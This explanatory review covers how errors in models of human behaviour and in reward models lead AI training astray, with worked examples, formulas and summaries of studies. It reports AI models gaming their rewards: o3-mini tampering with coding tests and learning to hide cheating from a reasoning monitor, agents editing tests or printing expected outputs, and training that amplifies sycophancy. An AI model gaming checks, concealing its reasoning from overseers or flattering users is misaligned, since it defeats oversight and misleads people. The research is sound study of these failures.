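The first experiment used three grids of eight by four squares. A player earned 3 for reaching a goal, 1 for getting stuck at a closer waypoint and nothing for falling into lava, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The system was given all of this except the value of the goal, which it had to infer from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. It assumed that the player was noisy but unbiased. The simulated players either underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too boldly, or were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, a larger bias led to a larger divergence and a larger error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

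The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 possible values, and each data set held 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways, and others had stopped training early, like a person still learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

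For the third experiment, ten people played a simplified version of the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled behavior. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-center. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually blended in more of the human behavior. The error in the inferred position shrank without sudden jumps as the model came closer to the human behavior.

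These experiments suggest that sudden failures are unlikely in simple tasks, but the tests were easy. The system had to find only one number each time, and the simulated person was a program that averaged ten players. Blending also moves the model straight towards the truth, so the third experiment could not reveal a model that is close to the truth but happens to be wrong in a way that causes failure. The simulated beginner's behavior also never changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose behavior changes while the system watches, and notes that earlier methods assume it stays fixed.

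### Goals that behavior cannot tell apart

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring the error by the squared distance between rewards. By that measure, a reward of 1 for success is far from a reward of 100 for success, though both lead to the same behavior, and a reward of 0.01 for success is close to a reward of 0.01 for failure, though they lead to opposite behavior. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

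By this measure, any mistake about how steeply a person discounts the future, however small, can lead to an inferred reward essentially unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person can travel from a start to an end either directly or through a halfway point, and the system assumes that they discount rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. Take any reward function that fits the person's behavior. Add 950 for the step from the start to the halfway point, and subtract 1,000 for the step from there to the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the changes cancel, because 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. The new reward function predicts the same behavior, so the system can't use the person's behavior to rule it out. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.94, the changes add 950 − 940 = 10 to the value of the indirect route, which can make it look better than the direct one. With larger numbers, a smaller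 error in the discount factor has the same effect.

Mistakes about how the world works cause the same problem. Suppose a floor is so slippery that anyone who tries to step right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so a person on the slippery floor would behave the same way under either. On a floor that isn't slippery, stepping right gets a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

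Misjudging how noisy people's choices are is comparatively harmless, as long as the noise is the same everywhere. Overestimating $\lambda$ by a factor of two halves all the inferred rewards and leaves their order unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same for a related method.

Hong and colleagues bound the error from a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate say there is no bound. The two results are compatible because the bound depends on the constant $c$. Adding 950 in one place and subtracting 1,000 in another does not change the predicted behavior, so the probability curve is flat in that direction, $c$ is zero and $2/c$ is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume there are no such directions, and there were none in their experiments, where only one number was unknown. A designer who knows nearly everything about a person's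 goal can therefore rely on their theorem, but one who is trying to find out what someone values in general cannot.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions makes a model count as fragile. A system biased toward simple reward functions might never select one containing an arbitrary value such as 950. They suggest restricting the reward functions that a system considers, which helps only if the true one is still included. The error can also be bounded in narrower settings. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a system that learns from comparisons using an imperfect model of the world, and shows that the resulting error adds a separate term to the ordinary sampling error.

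### Getting the kind of mistake wrong

A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

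Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four grids with patches of lava, where a person demonstrated the best route they could think of. They compared five kinds of mistake in the robot's list of available routes, with 24 cases of each. *Regret* is the reward the robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the wrong list instead of what it would have inferred from the right one.

| Where the best route is | The robot's list of routes | Mean regret |
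|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some of the person's | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Leaves out some and includes extra ones | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Includes extra ones | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Leaves out some and includes extra ones | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The average effects in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the robot's.

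The disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's list. Suppose the person knows only two routes, both long and with a lot of lava, and chooses the slightly better one. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot infers that the person wants a long trip through lava, the opposite of the truth. When the list includes everything the person considered, the chosen route can't be the worst unless it was the person's only option. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the list too long rather than too short. A longer list makes disasters less likely but doesn't prevent smaller errors like the one about the peanuts. Asking people to compare two answers avoids most of the problem because the options are known, but a rater who reads only the first answer hasn't compared them.

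Even when the options are clear, a system can mistake one kind of human error for another. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments and tested how well a system could identify their goals from 64 possibilities. When the system assumed that a biased person's errors were random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess.

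In one example, similar to the trip to the café, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too many steps away for them to take into account. A system that assumes the person's choices are noisy but far-sighted infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. More observations of the same person only make the system more confident in this wrong conclusion, because the error is systematic.

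In many cases, knowing what kind of bias the person had was enough. A system that assumed short-sightedness but got its degree wrong often did better than one that assumed random errors. The same was true of a system that confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting of the future and a fixed planning horizon.

A bias can make a person's goal easier to infer if the system models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their goal, so the system could infer almost nothing from their behavior. Its average log loss, a penalty for giving the true goal a low probability, was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for pure guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A system that correctly modeled their short planning horizon had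 a log loss of 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true goal a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this line of work to chatbots. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each human choice, and the reward model then gives less weight to choices that were probably biased by assuming a lower $\lambda$ for them. Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The resulting models favored biased answers significantly less than models trained in the usual way. The method doesn't require an exact theory of each bias, because choices with low weight have little effect on the reward model, but it does require a language model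 that can recognize the bias. The researchers corrected theirs with 20 labeled examples of each bias, and a developer would have no such examples for a bias that nobody has noticed.

### Preferences that are almost certain

The Bradley–Terry model is also a model of how people err, since it treats every upset as noise around a fixed difference in quality. Its sensitivity to small errors in lopsided comparisons carries over to pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A and C are two decent answers to a question and B is a string of insults. Raters have compared A with B and C with B, but never A with C. The model fills the gap by multiplying odds:

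$$\frac{P(A\succ C)}{P(C\succ A)} = \frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\times\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}.$$

If A beats B 99% of the time and C beats B 99% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the model implies that A and C are equally good. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, the odds are 999/99, or about 10, and the model implies that A beats C 91% of the time. In a thousand comparisons of A with B, this change means that one rater chose B, the insults, instead of ten.

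Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyze this effect. In their example, the data show A beating B 99% of the time and B beating C 2% of the time. Two models trained on these data learn slightly different values for the first preference, 99.99% and 98.01%, each about one point from the data. The second model implies that A and C are even. The first implies that A beats C about 99.5% of the time. (The paper gives 96%, but its own formula yields 99.5%.)

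They also derive an amplification factor, the rate at which an error in one preference changes another. When A and C are equally good and each beats B with probability $p$, the factor is $\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$.

| How often A and C each beat B | Change in A against C for each point of error in A against B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 90% | 2.8 points |
| 99% | 25 points |
| 99.9% | 250 points |

The last two figures apply only to very small errors, since no probability can change by 250 points. The cause is the factor $p(1-p)$, which also weakens Hong and colleagues' guarantee when choices are nearly certain. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate has no upper limit in any model of pairwise choices that depends smoothly on the difference between two scores, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a similar one would not help.

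Raters' random mistakes create a systematic error that makes strong answers look more alike than they are. Suppose A really beats B 99.9% of the time and C beats B 99% of the time, but raters click the wrong button in 1% of all comparisons. The recorded figures are then about 98.9% and 98.0%, and under the model, A would beat C 65% of the time instead of 91%. Collecting more comparisons would make the 65% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

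To see whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples, the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0% to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference between the first and the third swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. But some swings happened where the theory doesn't predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli suggest may be due to biases already in the language model or difficulties in training. The experiment therefore supports the general concern better than the exact formula.

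They suggest either accepting the sensitivity, which may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow area, or deliberately weakening near-certain preferences, which may suit a general-purpose model. Asking raters to rank three or more answers at a time also makes the model less sensitive but costs more.

When the choice between A and C matters, comparing them directly takes fewer comparisons than comparing each with B. If A and C are about equally good, a hundred direct comparisons give an estimate of the preference with a standard error of five percentage points. If A and C each beat B 99% of the time, reaching the same precision through B takes about 10,000 comparisons.

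## Training against a reward model that is almost right

Whatever its source, an error in a reward model can become an error in the behavior of the language model trained on it.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyzed how large that second error can be. (This is Xingcheng Xu, not the Xu who worked with Kankanhalli.) Xu treats training as a map from a reward function to a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and assumes that training finds the policy with the highest total reward. That total changes only gradually. If no single reward is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the best attainable total is wrong by at most

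$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With $\gamma = 0.98$, errors of 0.01 at every step can add up to 0.5. If the reward model scores a whole answer once, there are no later steps, and the total is off by at most 0.01.

But the best action can change abruptly. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a question at 1.00 and 0.99. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring answer gives the first one every time. The developer then retrains the reward model on slightly different data, and the second answer's score rises by 0.02 to 1.01. Now the language model gives the second answer every time. The flip distance here is 0.01, but it shrinks toward zero as the two scores get closer, so the amplification factor has no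 upper limit.

Near-ties are common in language because there are many ways to express a good answer. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else creates exact ties, since every line of reasoning that reaches the right answer earns 1.

### When the jump does harm

If the scores reflect what people want, the jump is harmless because the second answer was worth only 0.01 less than the first. This is another example of the flat maximum. More generally, if every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the top-scoring answer is worth at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the best one, because its own score can be $\varepsilon$ too high and the best answer's score $\varepsilon$ too low.

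The jump from one best-scoring answer to another does harm when the two answers have nearly equal scores but very different true values. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if its program passes all the tests. It earns 1 whether it fixes the bug or edits the tests. If editing the tests is the shorter change, a tiny bonus for shorter changes could make it the highest-scoring choice. The bonus only breaks the tie, because the large error was already in the reward, which gave full marks to a worthless change.

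Xu cites experiments in which OpenAI trained versions of its o3-mini model on coding tasks. When the grader could not detect tampering, attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. When the grader penalized tampering, the model did not cheat. In a related experiment, the researchers penalized the model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model cheated less, but it learned to keep the remaining cheating out of its reasoning, so the monitor almost never caught it. Xu reads this as a jump between two high-scoring strategies. But nobody knows how large the change in reward was, so the result is only weak evidence that small changes cause such jumps.

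Developers can also break ties on purpose. In another experiment that Xu describes, researchers rewarded correct answers and subtracted 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) that the reasoning ran over or under a requested length. Missing the target by 100 tokens lowered the reward by only 0.03, but the model learned to match the requested length, and it solved more problems than a model with a hard limit on length.

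### Choosing at random

Xu proves that a standard technique, *entropy regularization*, removes the jump. The developer adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to the reward. The best policy then gives each answer $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$, where $r(a)$ is the answer's score and $\alpha$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, answers scoring 1.00 and 0.99 get probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%. If the second score rises to 1.01, the percentages swap, so the first answer's probability falls by 5 points, compared with 100 points without regularization.

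For any set of actions, Xu's theorem limits the change in probability to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

With an error of 0.02, a temperature of 0.1 and no later steps, the limit is 10 points. With $\gamma = 0.98$, it is fifty times as large, or 500 points, which is too large to rule anything out. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for a single choice, but not necessarily for a long sequence of choices.

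Randomizing between two good answers barely lowers the average score, which stays above 0.99. Bad answers lower it more because there are so many more of them. The last column of this table adds a thousand answers that each score 0.50 to the original two.

| Temperature | First answer's share, scores 1.00 and 0.99 | First answer's share, scores 1.00 and 1.01 | Combined share of a thousand bad answers |
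|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the best) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 45% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 78% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 99.7% |

The KL penalty used in RLHF avoids most of this problem because it multiplies each answer's weight by the probability that the starting model gave it. Suppose the starting model gives each of the two good answers 45% of the time and one of the thousand bad answers the other 10% of the time. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the bad answers' combined share falls to about 0.08%, and the good answers still split the rest 52.5% to 47.5%.

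### Two reward models that differ slightly

Xu also tested the theory on a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, each with its own reward model. Xu trained two copies on the same data but slightly changed the safety reward model for the second. The two copies performed quite differently across a range of safety and human-value benchmarks unlike the training data. Xu trained a third copy with the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its performance also differed greatly from the first copy's.

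These results fit the theory but hardly test it. Xu calls the change to the reward model slight without measuring it, so we can't calculate an amplification factor. Xu also compares only one trained model per condition, and training the same model twice can give different results by chance. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

The KL penalty in these runs was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. At the exact optimum, an error of 0.01 in one answer's score would multiply that answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. One pass over the data probably stops well short of that optimum, but a penalty this weak does little to prevent jumps.

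### Why a low average error is not enough

The argument that the jump is harmless depends on the error being small for every answer. But developers can measure only the average error on a sample of answers, and training changes which answers the language model gives.

Suppose a language model's ordinary answers are all worth 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in 10,000 is a persuasive fabrication that is worth 0, but the reward model gives it a 1. The reward model's average error is 0.0001, which would look excellent in a test. Best-of-$N$ selection picks a fabrication whenever one is among the $N$ candidates. The chance of this is 0.16% with 16 candidates, 9.5% with a thousand and 63% with ten thousand.

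Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect. The fully trained model fabricates 1.5% of the time with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. Halving the coefficient also raises the average score from 0.51 to 0.84 and lowers the average true value from 0.49 to 0.16.

A low average error does guarantee a good result if it is low enough. If even the rarest answer makes up a share $m$ of the test data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means that no single answer's error can exceed $\varepsilon/m$. By the earlier argument, the regret (the value lost compared with the best policy) is then at most

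$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{m}.$$

In the example, $\varepsilon$ and $m$ are both 0.0001, so the limit is 2, which rules nothing out. For language, $m$ is far smaller. If each token of a 100-token answer had a probability of 50%, the whole answer would have a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and no achievable average error is that low.

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved general versions of both points in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret. They also showed that similar problems remain when the developer penalizes drift from a starting policy, as in RLHF.

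### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is a weak defense against rare answers because the divergence needed to make an answer certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Making a one-in-10,000 answer certain takes 9.2 nats of divergence, and making a one-in-a-billion answer certain takes only 20.7. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

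*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. Roughly, an error is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a size $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Suppose a language model behaves as before 99% of the time and otherwise gives only answers whose scores are at least 10,000 too high. Its average score rises by at least 100. If the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, this change produces about 100 units of divergence, so a penalty with $\beta$ above 1 outweighs the gain. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with probability $1/t^2$, it produces only 0.13 units. The model could gain even more by giving such answers less often and choosing ones with even larger errors, so no fixed $\beta$ is large enough to prevent this.

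Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. They also prove that with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true value. The second result doesn't cover the fabrication example, where the error never exceeds 1 but loosening the penalty still makes the answers worse because the highest-scoring answer is worthless.

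Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is good news for those models, but heavy-tailed quantities are common in practice, and they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors. For example, an agent might be rewarded for the money it earns, and one accounting mistake could add more to its recorded earnings than all its real trades.

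### How far to optimize

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human raters would have taken too many labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on comparisons it had labeled, then optimized answers against those models using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. As they optimized harder, the trained models' scores kept rising, but the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, a decline they called *overoptimization*.

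For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the best divergence is about 20. If $b$ is 0.5 instead, it is about 7. A developer who believed the first figure when the second was right would push almost three times too far. But the curve is fairly flat near its top, so this mistake would cost only 18% of the attainable gain. At 7.4 times the best divergence, the whole gain is gone.

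Xu describes a case in which human evaluators' ratings of a model rose by 9.4 points after RLHF, while its measured correctness fell by 1.8.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in direct preference optimization and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and the 2022 formula fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

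The 2022 study gave no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

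where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the penalty, since a small divergence allows only mild selection. The second comes from the data. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. They reveal nothing about any other answer, so the developer can do no better than to find the best of those $2pM$.

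With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, training reaches the second limit at a divergence of 6.4, and any further optimization is wasted or harmful. Ten times as much data raises that limit only to 8.7 and the maximum gain by 17%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, much more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$, even when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

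The idealized reward model in their proof cannot cause overoptimization, because it gives an average score to every answer that didn't appear in a comparison. A real reward model extrapolates, and sometimes gives an unfamiliar answer a very high score. Aouad and colleagues mention one remedy from earlier work, which is to score unfamiliar answers pessimistically. This works only if the data cover the kinds of answers a good policy would give.

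### How many wrong labels training tolerates

Many errors in reward models begin as wrong labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that 20 to 40% of the comparisons developers use are wrong. To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarize posts and hold conversations. They treated a larger reward model's labels as correct, then corrupted a chosen share of them.

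Below 30% noise, each additional ten points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, training still improved the model on balance, but at 50% it made the model worse. A stronger KL penalty didn't help and sometimes hurt.

If a share $n$ of labels is reversed at random, a true preference of $p$ appears in the data as $n + (1-2n)p$, so every difference from 50% shrinks to $1-2n$ times its true size. To measure a close preference as precisely as with correct labels, the developer needs $1/(1-2n)^2$ times as many comparisons. The damage accelerates because this multiplier grows faster as $n$ approaches 50%.

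| Share of labels reversed | Signal that remains | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

Several similar experiments, on tasks whose answers a program can check, found that training can tolerate many errors in the rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's accuracy on a standard test still rose from 5% to over 70%, close to the result with correct rewards. But they also got over 70% by rewarding phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from abilities the model already had, and the test couldn't show how much it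 had learned from the noisy rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and training reinforced the ones that passed more tests than the group's average. The researchers added noise by reversing all the test results for a group with a set probability. Up to 20% noise, the final score stayed within one point of the score from clean training. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The table's formula applies here too, because reversing a group's results reverses the lesson from that problem, so on average a share $1-2n$ of the correct lesson remains.

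Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of why training survives. What matters in their model is

$$J = P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

While $J$ is above zero, right answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average, and training gradually replaces the wrong ones. Noise slows this process but doesn't change the end result. When $J$ is below zero, wrong answers gradually replace right ones. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, accuracy did begin to fall with training once $J$ dropped below zero.

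Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute these reassuring results. They rechecked a data set that earlier researchers had treated as 100% wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After they removed the right answers, training on the rest gave accuracy 8 to 10% lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model for formatting its answers correctly. Even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and they found no harmless level of noise. Five algorithms that might have made training more robust to noise did not restore the lost accuracy.

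They also tested real human mistakes. In 600 examples from a popular data set for turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected errors in 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how small a loss must be for training to count as robust. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval would include a loss like the one Zhu and Kang measured at 10% noise.

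The studies also differ in the type of error they used. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a program that wrongly passed once would usually fail the next time. Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong answers, which they argue is more realistic because a checking program makes the same mistake every time.

However, fixed errors alone don't explain the damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but their performance on graph problems fell at 50%, as did that of Llama models. If 70% of the labels for a comparison between two options were reversed, they would teach the wrong preference. Wrong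 answers to different mathematics problems mostly have little in common, so they probably don't teach a single wrong habit, while the correct answers all reward sound reasoning.

Errors are most dangerous when they follow a pattern. Suppose a checker passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, which gives a high $J$ of 0.85 by Rad and colleagues' formula. Suppose also that the wrong answers it passes are all of one kind, such as programs that detect the test and print the expected output, and that it passes this kind every time. Those programs are then rewarded more often than right answers, 100% of the time compared with 90%, so training favors them once the model has discovered them.

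In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with AI judges, whose errors tend to follow patterns. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's final score was 0.869, compared with 0.884 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings kept rising. Each setting had only one run, and the weaker judge also made more errors overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of patterned errors. But the decline looks like overoptimization, and random reversals of up to 30% caused no similar decline.

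## Raters who slightly favor agreement, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human raters' mistakes can also follow a pattern, such as a slight preference for answers that agree with the user. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and says they think it does. One answer agrees, and another explains that muscle doesn't turn into fat. If raters choose the first answer a little too often, training can make a model more prone to *sycophancy*, which means endorsing what users believe even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference grows during training.

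### From 55% to 93%

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score for agreeing answers is then higher by $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20.

The starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Training with a KL penalty multiplies these odds by $e^{0.2\beta}$. Here and below, $\beta$ is the strength of optimization rather than the penalty coefficient, as it was earlier. The strength is one divided by that coefficient, so a strength of 10 means a coefficient of 0.1. The table shows how often the fully trained model agrees with false beliefs.

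| Strength β | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time | 50% | 51% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 20% | 27% | 65% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 20% | 36% | 93% |

At a strength of 10, a five-point lean among raters raises agreement by 45 points, an amplification factor of 9. The rise is smooth, unlike the jumps between nearly tied behaviors, but it is so steep that training nearly eliminates agreement when raters' preference for it is a few points below 50% and makes it the norm when their preference is a few points above.

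The reward model in this example predicts the raters' choices perfectly. By the raters' standard, the trained model is slightly better than the original, so a developer who asks similar people which of the two they prefer will not discover the problem.

### The covariance result

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes how often the behavior occurs by

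$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when answers that show the behavior tend to have a higher $e^{\beta r}$ than the rest. In the example at strength 10, $e^{\beta r}$ is 7.44 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.44 = 1.03, and $Z$ is 2.29, so agreement rises by 0.45, from 20% to 65%.

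When optimization is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so the direction of the change depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. This gap equals the raters' *log-odds tilt*. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, there are log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. The tilt is the average of these log-odds, weighted by how often the starting model would produce each pair.

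The gap and the tilt are equal only if the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. If it can't, the gap may be smaller than the tilt or even have the opposite sign. Shapira and colleagues bound how far the two can differ. If all the preferences lie between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.20 guarantees a positive gap as long as the model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

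A developer can measure the gap before training, because the formula uses only the starting model's answers and the reward model's scores. For each prompt, the developer collects some answers that agree with the user and some that correct the user, scores them with the reward model, and compares the two groups' averages. This takes far less compute than training a model and then testing it for sycophancy.

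The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the behavior. Shapira and colleagues note that training has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge, but this protection weakens under strong optimization. A model that initially agrees with false beliefs 1% of the time would reach 7% at an optimization strength of 10 and 36% at 20.

A similar formula holds for best-of-N selection, with an answer's rank among the starting model's answers in place of $e^{\beta r}$. In the simple example, the best of 16 candidates is an agreeing answer 97% of the time, because selection picks an agreeing answer whenever the candidates include one. This would be true even if the gap were 0.001. But real answers also differ in clarity, detail and other ways. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gap of 0.20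 raises agreement only to about 26%.

### How the average gap can mislead

Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring answers matter much more than the average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09 because the fawning answers lose so often.

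A test based on the mean reward gap would therefore predict that training reduces sycophancy, which is true for very weak optimization. But at a strength of 10, training eliminates the fawning answers and favors the mild ones, and agreement rises from 20% to 93%. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a few brilliant corrections reverse a rise in agreement once optimization is strong enough. A developer can avoid both errors by comparing the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ at the intended strength, although a small sample can easily miss rare answers with very high scores.

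### Measuring the gap in real reward models

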